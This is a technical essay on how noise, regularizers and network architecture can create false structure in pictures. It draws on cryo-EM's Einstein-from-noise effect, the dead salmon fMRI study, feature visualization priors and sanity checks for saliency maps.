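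In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026) generated 1,000 micrographs of pure noise and searched them using 20 views of a malaria parasite's ribosome as templates, which gave 200,000 patches. The program RELION then sorted and averaged the patches without a starting template, and the averages closely resembled the 20 views. The same happened with the enzyme beta-galactosidase. A three-dimensional reconstruction from 20,000 patches had a correlation of 0.9 with the enzyme's template. Topaz, a widely used neural network for finding particles, also introduced reproducible structure into noise.

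Selection produces this result without any alignment. If the program in the sign-flip example discards the images that correlate negatively with the template instead of flipping them, the average of the rest still tends to 0.80 noise levels times the template. A stricter rule increases the bias. If the program keeps only images whose component along the template exceeds three noise levels, it keeps about one in 740, and their average tends to 3.3 noise levels times the template. The average of a thousand images selected this way correlates with the template at 0.72, compared with 0.24 for a thousand flipped images. The bias appears even if all later processing is correct, so it is hard to notice for someone who receives only the selected patches.

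Such suspicions still come up. *Serious issues with cryo-EM structures of human prothrombinase* argues that a published structure of a blood-clotting complex shows contacts between proteins that are not real. The critics at first suspected Einstein from noise, partly because the map looked like a blob, which didn't fit its stated resolution, and lacked the helices and sheets that proteins normally have.

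### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which tend to follow brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels. In the usual analysis, a program tests each voxel separately for a difference in signal between, say, looking at photographs and resting. It then colours the voxels where a difference that large would be unlikely by chance.

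Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people, as part of a social perspective-taking task that they later gave to human volunteers. In Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), Bennett recalls that he processed the scan in early 2008, while he was helping his co-adviser George Wolford with a talk on false positives. He expected to find a few active voxels, but he was astonished that three of them lay together along the midline of the salmon's brain, where a real response would have been easy to believe.

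Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel with no response would pass less than once in a thousand tests. Chance alone would produce about eight on average. The excess is not evidence that the salmon responded, because neighbouring voxels share some of their noise. False positives therefore occur in clusters, and their number varies more than it would if the voxels were independent.

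The problem is the number of tests. Suppose that a researcher runs 50,000 independent tests where there is nothing to find, each at p = 0.001. About 50 will come out positive, and the number will usually be between 36 and 64. The chance of getting none is less than one in a billion billion. There are two common ways to correct for this:

- **Familywise error correction** limits the chance of even one false positive anywhere. The simplest form divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each of the 50,000 tests would have to pass at p = 0.000001.
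- **False discovery rate correction** limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a researcher reports. If 200 of the 50,000 tests came out positive at p = 0.001, up to about 50 of them would probably be false, a quarter of the total.

Bennett and colleagues applied both corrections to the salmon. No active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the corrected threshold to 0.25.

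So the study supports fMRI with proper statistics, but many people have taken it as evidence against fMRI altogether. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, partly blame the study's only figure, which shows the coloured voxels before correction, while only the text mentions that they disappear afterwards. They recommend printing both images. Because the original data are lost, they scanned another dead salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard, and again found coloured voxels that disappeared after correction. They also displayed the values below the threshold in fainter colours. This revealed noise throughout the image, unrelated to the fish's anatomy, which a viewer could not have known from a few coloured voxels on a plain background. Showing these values is useful even after correction, because a cluster of noise will sometimes survive it.

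According to the researchers' figures in Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, 25–40% of published fMRI papers did not correct for multiple tests when the salmon study was presented, and the share had fallen to 10% by the time the study won an Ig Nobel Prize. The study may have contributed to the drop, but the timing alone can't establish that.

Correction also hides weak but real responses. Taylor and colleagues reanalyzed a study of 47 people, leaving out one person at a time. Leaving out one person reduced the number of significant clusters by 25%, and leaving out another increased it by 18%, though the underlying maps hardly changed. A blank area on a corrected map is therefore poor evidence that nothing happens there.

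### Tests for a computed picture

The most useful precaution is to run the whole pipeline on noise, because the bias may enter at a step nobody thinks to test. In the ribosome example, RELION started without a template, so testing RELION alone on unselected noise would have missed the source of the false structure. The noise should also resemble the noise in the real data, so Vargas and colleagues were right to take theirs from the same micrographs. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, describe a partial version of this test for cryo-EM. They replace only the fine detail in the images with noise and process the images as usual. Any apparent fine detail in the result then comes from the processing. For neural networks, one counterpart of the dead salmon is a network with random weights.

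If noise gives the same picture, the picture is no longer evidence for the structure, but the structure may still exist. Comparing numbers can then help. In the sign-flip example, pure noise gives an average of 0.80 times the noise level, and a signal at half the noise level gives 0.90. No viewer could tell the two pictures apart, but with 100,000 images the random error in the average is only about 0.002, so the difference is easy to measure. The comparison requires a good estimate of the noise level, because an estimate 11% too low would make pure noise look like the weak signal.

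It also helps to change the template. If the data are noise, an unrelated template will produce a second average that looks like the new template and has almost no correlation with the first. If the data contain a strong enough signal, the average will show the signal instead. Suppose that each image contains a picture at six times the noise level and that the template's correlation with this picture is only 0.5. The program then chooses the right sign 99.9% of the time, and the average shows the picture. (With 10,000 pixels, the picture is still invisible in any single image, since it adds only about 6% of the noise level to a typical pixel.) The new template must have something in common with the true picture, or the program can't align the images and a real structure will vanish as well. A template based on a rival hypothesis about the structure is therefore usually better than an unrelated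 image. In feature visualization, the regularizer's prior can act like a template, so the equivalent test is to change that prior.

Finally, a researcher should count every comparison, including those that never reach the published figure. In cryo-EM, these include the positions the program tried and the patches it discarded. In feature visualization, they include the units someone looked at, the settings they tried and the pictures they left out. Someone who views 500 channels under 20 settings has seen 10,000 pictures. If one picture in a thousand looks like a dog by chance, about ten of them will, and a figure showing the best six could look convincing. Nobody knows the chance rate in advance, but a researcher can estimate it by making 10,000 pictures from a control with no dog detectors and asking people who don't know where the pictures came from to count the dogs.

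## Measure what the regularizer adds to the image

Without a regularizer, a feature visualization is mostly noise. But a regularizer can also add structure to the image, much as the photograph of Einstein added a face to averaged noise. Anyone judging a visualization therefore has to estimate how much of it came from the regularizer.

### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise arises as the gradient passes back through the network. Many convolutional layers have a stride, meaning the filter skips positions. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row. Every second pixel then lies in two windows, and the others lie in one. If the filter's weights are all equal, the gradient along the row alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions the values are 1, 2 and 4, which makes a checkerboard. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the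 gradient reaches only that value. These patterns depend on the layout of the layers, regardless of what the unit detects, and every optimization step adds them to the image again.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues call strides and pooling an important part of the cause of the noise, but they don't fully understand it. The training data probably contribute too. Photographs contain much less fine detail than coarse structure, so a unit's weights on the finest detail hardly affect its response to photographs, and training does little to correct them. Activation maximization can exploit those weights fully. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* calls the results "neural illusions", inputs that never occur in natural data but to which the network responds with high confidence.

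Newer networks make the problem worse. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, visualized all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Even with the regularizers of Olah and colleagues, the pictures had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do. The researchers had not seen this in older networks such as VGG.

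### What each regularizer removes and adds

A penalty on squared pixel values limits contrast but treats coarse and fine patterns alike. Frequency penalties target the noise more directly. Total variation penalizes the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and other methods blur the image slightly at every step. But an edge is also a large difference between neighbouring pixels, so these methods weaken real edges along with the noise. If a unit detects fine stripes, a strong penalty can erase the stripes and leave a smooth patch of the right colour. Bilateral filters preserve edges better because they average mainly pixels of similar brightness. *SALVE* (2025) still uses some of these older tools, combining total variation, a squared-pixel penalty and random transformations to visualize SAE features.

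It also matters whether the program blurs the whole image or only the update. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) showed that blurring the whole image after each step is equivalent to penalizing squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The program blurs early contributions to the image again at every later step. If it blurs only the update, it blurs each contribution once, and fine detail can build up.

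For the "king crab" class of the classifier VGG19, the researchers found that blurring only the updates gave fine detail alone, while blurring the image gave coarse structure as well. Some of the pictures made by blurring the image also showed people holding the crab, as some ImageNet photographs do. The people probably reflect a real association in the network, which someone who saw only the other pictures would have missed. A regularizer can therefore hide real structure as well as add false structure.

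Random transformations before each step preserve only patterns that excite the unit in many positions. Suppose the program shifts the image by −16 to 16 pixels, and a linear unit reads one fixed part of the image. Averaging over the 33 positions leaves a wave that repeats every 8 pixels with 3% of its effect on the unit, and one that repeats every 256 pixels with 97%. Deeper units often respond to an edge even if it moves a little, so real edges survive better than a checkerboard that has to line up with the stride.

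Transformations can add their own artifacts to the image. Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, applied many regularizers to the same channel of a network that detects artificial lesions in brain scans. Rotation, translation and resizing caused artifacts at the image borders, and random crops made the image look strongly zoomed in. Crops may also explain some repetition. If each step uses only a random quarter of the image, an image filled with copies of a pattern scores better than an image with one copy. With such crops, an image full of dogs is weak evidence that the unit responds to groups of dogs.

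The Fourier parameterization stores the image as a sum of waves and lets the coarse waves change faster. In theory this affects only how the optimizer reaches the best image, but in practice the optimizer stops long before reaching it. Olah and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the parameterization was only speeding up the search or also acting as a regularizer. With all other regularizers off, it still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

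Learned priors are the strongest kind of regularizer. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a generator trained on photographs and searched only the images that the generator can produce. This removes noise, but it also excludes any strange input that the unit responds to but the generator can't produce. The generator can also add whole objects and backgrounds.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), on features inside image-generating models, gives a recent example of the problem. When optimization started from random noise, every SAE feature in the comparison produced a picture indistinguishable from noise. When it started from an image already steered towards the feature, SAE features produced leaf-like shapes and faded flowers, and ordinary channels produced feathers and trees. The researchers made such starting images the default. But the flowers may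 already have been in the starting image. Printing that image beside the result would show whether they were, as would starting from an image steered towards a different feature.

The diversity term, which makes several pictures of one unit differ, can also add objects, such as the stray eyes that Olah and colleagues warned of. For each picture, the program computes how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places. It rewards the pictures for differing in these values, even if the differences have nothing to do with the unit. If a pair of eyes makes one picture less like the others without changing the unit's activation, the total score rises and the eyes stay. The differences may also be unnatural. For a unit that responds to several kinds of ball, the term did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

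### The picture as a compromise with the prior

Most of these regularizers fit one formula. Let $p(x)$ be the prior, which gives the probability of each image $x$ before we consider the unit. Now give more weight to images that excite the unit:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. The most probable image under $q$ is the one that maximizes $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$. Ordinary regularized optimization maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, which is the same thing with $\beta = 1$ and a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) interprets earlier methods this way: having no regularizer means treating all images as equally likely, and a squared-pixel penalty means assuming a simple Gaussian prior. (Random transformations fit less neatly, because they replace $s$ with its average over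 many versions of the image.)

For a linear unit we can work out the picture exactly. Let $s(x) = w^\top x$, where $w$ holds the unit's weights, and let the prior be Gaussian with a uniform grey image as its mean. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how each pair of pixels varies together. The program then maximizes

$$\beta w^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $\beta w = \Sigma^{-1}x$, so the picture is

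$$x^* = \beta\,\Sigma w$$

With only a limit on overall magnitude, the picture would be proportional to $w$, as in the earlier two-pixel example, and would show exactly what the unit responds to. The prior multiplies this picture by $\Sigma$. The product $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between each pixel and the unit's activation, so it includes whatever tends to accompany the thing the unit detects. For example, if a unit reads only one pixel, the picture is a soft blob around that pixel, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike. Similarly, a prior trained on photographs of dogs could add eyes to the picture of a unit that detects only fur.

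The effect is easy to measure by frequency. If image statistics are the same everywhere in the image, $\Sigma$ multiplies each wave's strength by the prior's power at that frequency and leaves its phase unchanged. In photographs, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the number of cycles per image. A random filter with a flat spectrum has equally strong waves with random phases. The table shows the strength of some waves in such a filter's picture, relative to the wave with one cycle. The last column is for MACO, which fixes each wave's strength to its average in photographs.

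| Cycles per image | Limit on magnitude only | Gaussian prior | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 16 | 1 | 1/256 | 1/16 |

The Gaussian prior gives one cycle 256 times the weight of 16 cycles, so the random filter's visualization looks like soft clouds. The smoothness comes entirely from the prior, since the filter has none. The positions of the clouds depend on the filter's phases, so they come from the unit. Twenty random filters would give twenty different cloud patterns, and a viewer might conclude that all twenty detect soft, rounded shapes.

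The faint detail still helps activate the unit. A two-dimensional image has many more fine waves than coarse ones, and for this filter the waves between 16 and 32 cycles contribute about as much activation as those between 1 and 2. A detail's visibility can therefore be a poor guide to how much it excites the unit.

The linear case also shows how the Fourier parameterization can act as a prior. Suppose the image is $x = Az$, where $A$ scales each wave by its usual strength in photographs. If we start from grey and take $t$ plain gradient steps of size $\epsilon$ on $z$, we get $x = \epsilon t\,AA^\top w$. This is the same image as before, with $\Sigma = AA^\top$ and $\beta = \epsilon t$, so for a linear unit, stopping early is equivalent to a Gaussian prior.

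### Realistic pictures and what they cost

MACO made legible pictures of vision transformers possible without a trained generator. Its prior can't supply the content of a particular class, because the fixed wave strengths are the same for every class. The features that distinguish its picture of a shark from its picture of a candle must come from the network, through the phases. But the strengths contain no information about the unit. If a linear unit responded only to stripes of 16 cycles, MACO would draw them at a sixteenth of the strength of the coarsest wave, and the other waves would keep their random starting phases.

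Fel and colleagues removed each ingredient in turn on the transformer FlexiViT to see what it contributed. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by their features in a classifier and is lower when the sets are more alike. Removing the random crops and added noise raised the class score from 5.05 to 11.7, but it also raised the FID from 208 to 325. The crops and noise therefore made the images more realistic but cut the class score by more than half. MACO still did better than the older Fourier method on both measures, with a class score of 5.12 against 3.22 and an FID of 211 against 259.

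A test with 174 people gives better evidence that the pictures are informative. Participants had to pick which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would excite a unit more. They did better with MACO's pictures than with the older ones, which were not significantly better than no pictures. A prior that only made pictures more attractive could not produce this result. But the test covered only output units, and Fel and colleagues warn that showing a spurious feature may require a picture that departs from natural frequencies.

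*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. To visualize a class, it uses random photographs of that class as references. To visualize a unit inside the network, it uses the image patches that activate the unit most, and it also weights the activations by their estimated relevance to the unit.

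VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognize than MACO's. ResNet50, the classifier being visualized, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the right class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, recognized 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL's FID was also far lower, at 59 compared with 361, but this is weak evidence because FID compares the kind of statistics that VITAL matches. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is "aligned with our objective".

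VITAL's realism comes largely from the references, and so does the content of its class pictures. In the basic version for classes, the class unit's own weights affect neither the choice of photographs nor the matching. If the "candle" unit responded only to flames, the picture could still show a whole candle. The network classifies the pictures with high accuracy, which shows that they excite the right unit, but most photographs of candles would too. The evidence is better for units inside the network, since they determine which patches the program uses. In a study with 58 people, participants found VITAL's pictures of such units closer than MACO's to the patches that excite them, but this is expected because VITAL copies the patches' statistics.

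Diffusion models offer a more flexible prior. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. To visualize a unit, a program adds the gradient of the unit's activation at each step. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (2023), Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues tried this on network models of neurons in macaque V4, a visual area of the brain. They generated images with one set of models and tested them on another.

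| Model that generated the image | Tested on | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Same architecture | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Other architecture | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Same architecture | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Other architecture | 4.42 | 5.50 |

All the differences except the first were statistically significant. Here realism did not reduce activation, and the prior probably helped by keeping the search away from quirks of one model. Those quirks are a nuisance when studying a brain, but they may be what someone studying the network is looking for. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues caution that extra priors can obscure a model's biases.

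Zhao and Wang (2026) combined a diffusion model with an autoencoder whose prior depends on activations in *Structured Visual Landscape*, and reported better realism and control of activation than a recent competing method. This design probably makes it harder to separate the unit's contribution from the prior's, because changing one changes the other.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a principle. They look for a distribution of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level and which is otherwise as close as possible to natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For any distribution $q$,

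$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \beta\,E_q[s] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) - \log Z$$

where $q_\beta(x) = p(x)e^{\beta s(x)}/Z$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand side is smallest when $q = q_\beta$, so the answer is the same formula as before. The difference is that their program, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model to draw approximate samples from this distribution, whereas ordinary optimization looks for its peak.

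Sampling avoids the bias of showing only the most probable image, which is atypical when a distribution covers many pixels. Under the Gaussian prior alone, for example, the most probable image is uniform grey, which does not look like a photograph. But sampling also adds random detail from the prior. For the linear unit, a sample is $\beta\Sigma w$ plus a random image unrelated to $w$. Suppose a grey-scale image has 224 by 224 pixels, the activation is five standard deviations above average, and we measure every wave relative to its usual strength. The unit's part then has a squared length of 25 and the random part about 50,000. Deep units can reshape much more of an image, but a detail in a single sample is still weak evidence, and it is better to rely on details that recur across many samples.

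Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, after tuning each method to reach about the same activation. For 100 random features, EnergyDPS's pictures scored best on two automatic measures of image quality. All four human raters, who didn't know which method made each picture, found its concepts clearer than MACO's, by between 0.13 and 2.55 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The comparison with MACO is doubtful, however, because the paper describes its version of MACO as optimizing pixels directly, whereas the original optimizes only phases.

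In a more revealing test, the researchers replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces. One quality score fell from 0.579 to 0.479, but the other barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74, and both stayed above MACO's. A face model is a poor prior for features such as mesh textures or tennis balls, so scores this high mostly reflect the diffusion model's ability to generate realistic images.

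### How to measure the prior's share

A researcher can change the settings one at a time and record how the picture changes. This is feasible on one H100 processor, where EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per picture. Testing five regularizer strengths with each of three priors on 21 units (the one of interest and 20 random ones) requires 315 pictures, which would take 8.4 hours.

The sweep of strengths should start with a regularizer so weak that the picture is mostly noise and continue until the activation falls to that of an ordinary photograph. A detail already faintly visible in the noise probably comes from the unit, while one that appears only at strong settings, as the activation falls, probably comes from the regularizer. With guided diffusion, the equivalent is to vary the weight on the unit's activation. Zhou and colleagues did this for one feature, generating 2,000 pictures at each setting.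 As the average activation rose from 6.2 to 16.2, the pictures' statistical distance from unguided ones rose from 30 to 65. The distance between two unguided sets was only 0.3, so the feature was clearly changing the pictures.

For another feature, weakly exciting pictures showed surfaces and lines resembling a tennis court, while strongly exciting ones showed a tennis ball. The unit may respond slightly to courts, or the prior may just put a court around a ball. A sweep can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the unit on photographs of empty courts could.

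A sweep can also fail to reveal the prior's contribution at all. For the linear unit, a stronger penalty only makes $\Sigma w$ fainter. Once the program rescales the contrast for display, every picture in the sweep is identical, so the clouds look like a robust finding.

Swapping the prior reveals this failure. With a flat prior, the clouds turn into noise, although the phase of each wave stays the same. If the content changes with the prior, as when faces appear under a prior trained on faces, it did not come from the unit alone. The priors should be of different kinds, for example total variation, MACO and a diffusion model. Two generators trained on ImageNet may agree because they learned the same associations between objects and backgrounds. If a detail disappears and the activation stays low whatever the settings, the new prior may be unable to produce that detail.

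Pictures of random units from the same layer, made under the same settings, show how much coherence to expect whichever unit is chosen. If people who don't know which unit is which find the random pictures as clear as those of the unit being studied, the prior is contributing a lot. In a small test by Zhou and colleagues, which used the same sampler for both groups, the language model GPT-5.4 judged the shared concept clear for 74% of SAE features and 28% of random neurons. The prior therefore does not make every unit look meaningful. But random neurons may detect real things, so they don't isolate the prior's effect, and a comparison with an untrained network tests something different. Olah and colleagues also found that random directions in activation space often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons.

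Finally, papers should report the activation each published picture reaches beside the highest activation on a large set of photographs. If the picture's activation is far below this natural maximum, the prior has outweighed the search for high activation, and the image may be realistic but shows little of what excites the unit. For example, Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER, which searches for words to give an image generator, on a feature for which other methods reached about 15. DEXTER's best picture reached 1.4. An activation far above the natural maximum is also a warning, since the picture may trigger responses that never occur with photographs.

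An image can reach the feature's natural maximum and still contain details that the regularizer added. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with both an SAE feature and a text prompt describing a great white shark. As they increased the prompt's influence, the pictures changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18, so the activation alone would not have shown that the prompt was responsible. Painting out a suspicious detail, such as a shark or a stray pair of eyes, and running the image through the network again shows how much the activation depends on it.

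## Compare a trained network with a scrambled one

Swapping the prior shows what the regularizer adds to a picture, but it leaves the network's architecture unchanged, so it can't show how much structure the architecture adds. To find that out, a researcher can keep the architecture, scramble the learned weights and make the picture again. Like the dead salmon in the scanner, the scrambled network should contain nothing to find, so any pattern that still appears can be explained without learning.

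Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this comparison into a standard test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They designed it for saliency maps, so their results don't carry over directly to activation maximization, but the test's design and most of the later criticisms do.

### How the tests work

One test is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. In the earlier toy unit, changing the weights to −0.4 and 0.9 changes the gradient from (3, −1) to (−0.4, 0.9), so a map of the gradient changes completely. A program that only traced outlines in the photograph would draw the same map both times.

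Adebayo and colleagues scrambled weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back toward the input until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also scrambled one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be marked as a 7, and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the training images to their shuffled labels. A large network can do this by memorizing the images, but this one did no better than chance on new images. It had been trained on real images without learning how they relate to their correct labels. If its maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps can't explain how an image leads to its correct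 label.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3 and on two small networks, one with convolutions and one without. The small networks had learned to classify either handwritten digits from MNIST or pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The label test used only the small networks.

The researchers compared maps using four measures. The first two are rank correlations, which order the pixels of each map by importance and compare the orders, one with the signs of the values and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a map. When the researchers compared real saliency maps with random noise, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

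### Which maps changed

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient of the class score at each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's channels, weighted by their gradients | Map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each nonlinear layer | Hardly any change |
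| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation | Hardly any change |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the image | Looked similar, but signed rank correlation fell to zero |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Looked similar, but signed rank correlation fell to zero |

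In one example, the researchers scrambled several blocks of Inception v3, and a junco, a small bird, was still recognizable in the integrated gradients map of its photograph. But the signed rank correlation had fallen to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

GradCAM's result is less clear than the table suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps for the scrambled Inception v3 were about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's were. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing, and notes that the measures sometimes showed a change when the maps looked much the same.

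Adebayo and colleagues tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They made two Guided Backpropagation maps for the same X-ray, one with the trained weights and one with random weights. The maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have learned from the first map how the network estimated the child's age.

The label test gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, many values changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see.

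### Why the outline survives

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training data, but its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted in a map may conclude that the network recognized the bird, although the outline was already in the photograph.

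An untrained network can also act as an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that applies one small filter everywhere, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. In one dimension, suppose the filter has weights 1, −3 and 1, and a row of pixels jumps from brightness 1 to brightness 5. In the dark part the response is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and in the bright part it is −5. The network sets both to zero, so slightly changing a pixel away from the jump has no effect. At the last dark pixel the response is 1 − 3 + 5 = 3, which the network keeps because it is positive. The gradient is therefore 1, −3 and 1 at the three pixels around the jump and zero elsewhere, so the map marks the edge even though the weights could be random. The researchers suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

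Multiplying by the input preserves an outline more directly. A black pixel has the value zero, so gradient × input gives it zero importance whatever the weights are. So does integrated gradients if the blank image is black. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and every such map is empty outside the digit. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the digit still dominated the product.

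The architecture also acts as a prior, because an untrained convolutional network preserves much of an image's layout. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) cite an experiment in which a simple classifier misread only 2% of MNIST digits, though its only input was the features of a small convolutional network with random weights. In feature visualization, the architecture's effects include the checkerboards from strides and pooling.

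### Signs and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly, who helped develop integrated gradients, objected to the workshop paper's numbers. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, blamed the high correlations on two choices: ignoring the signs, and counting pixels that had to be zero. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and all other values are independent. Without signs, the zeros tie for last place in both rankings, and for large maps the rank correlation is

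$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

If half the pixels are zero in both maps, the rank correlation between their absolute values is 0.86, and if 80% are zero, it is 0.98, although the maps share only the black background. If the signs are kept, the zeros rank in the middle, between the negative and positive values, and the correlation is zero.

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels. The unsigned correlation between the trained and scrambled networks' maps fell only to about 0.4, because both maps were still multiplied by the same image. Random numbers multiplied by the same digit image gave a correlation of 0.42.

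Adebayo and colleagues replied in *Sanity Checks* by reporting the correlations both with and without signs. They agreed that the signed correlation falls to zero, but argued that an analyst looking at the picture could still mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. Sundararajan and Taly had conceded that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and suggested showing positive and negative values separately. This helps, but the digit remained visible even when Adebayo and colleagues used different colours for the two signs. Integrated gradients therefore depend on the weights, but a viewer can easily miss this.

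In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication from integrated gradients on an Inception network. This roughly halved the SSIM between maps from the original and scrambled networks. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, scrambling the weights changed both versions. They attribute this partly to adding up the many values that represent each word, since positive and negative values cancel. A method that fails this test on images may therefore pass it on text.

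### When a random network gives the right map

The task can also decide the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond mainly to the digit too. The two maps would then be similar even if the saliency method were perfect.

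So they designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere else:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each to 99% accuracy.
- They put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes, with an accuracy of about 77%.

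On all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. For the paired photographs of an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, which determined the label, while the random network's map highlighted both. The plain gradient also passed on the tasks with added shapes and paired photographs. Yona and Greenfeld still think nobody should explain a network with a method whose output doesn't depend on it. But they argue that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods passed their version.

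They judged example maps by eye, without a similarity measure, but a map that switches from two objects to the relevant one is still good evidence that Guided Backpropagation does not simply ignore the weights. However, if random weights produce the same map for the bone X-ray, that map can't be evidence of what the network learned about bones, even if the method works well on pictures of espresso. Someone judging a particular picture should therefore run the test on that picture instead of relying on whether the method passed elsewhere.

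### The problem with scrambling from the top

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) noticed that methods that did badly on the cascading test did well on occlusion tests, which blur the regions that a map ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. In these tests on three ImageNet classifiers, Guided Backpropagation outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels by passing shares of it back through the layers. The researchers acknowledge that occlusion tests are imperfect too, because blurring makes images less natural.

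They offer two explanations for the conflict. The first is that SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, so it is close to zero for maps of independent noise. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an unfair advantage.

The other explanation is that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of the classifier VGG-16, scrambled the rest five times and made LRP maps. Features such as a golf ball and the outline of a fish stayed visible, while grass and water stayed mostly blank.

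Strong activations also tend to survive scrambling. Suppose one group of inputs to a neuron is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the new weights are random with a mean of zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time, according to a theorem by Binder and colleagues. Even more of the activations survive in networks with skip connections, which copy them past a layer. When the researchers scrambled one layer near the top of such a network, ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones. The map also stayed similar, as a faithful map should in that case.

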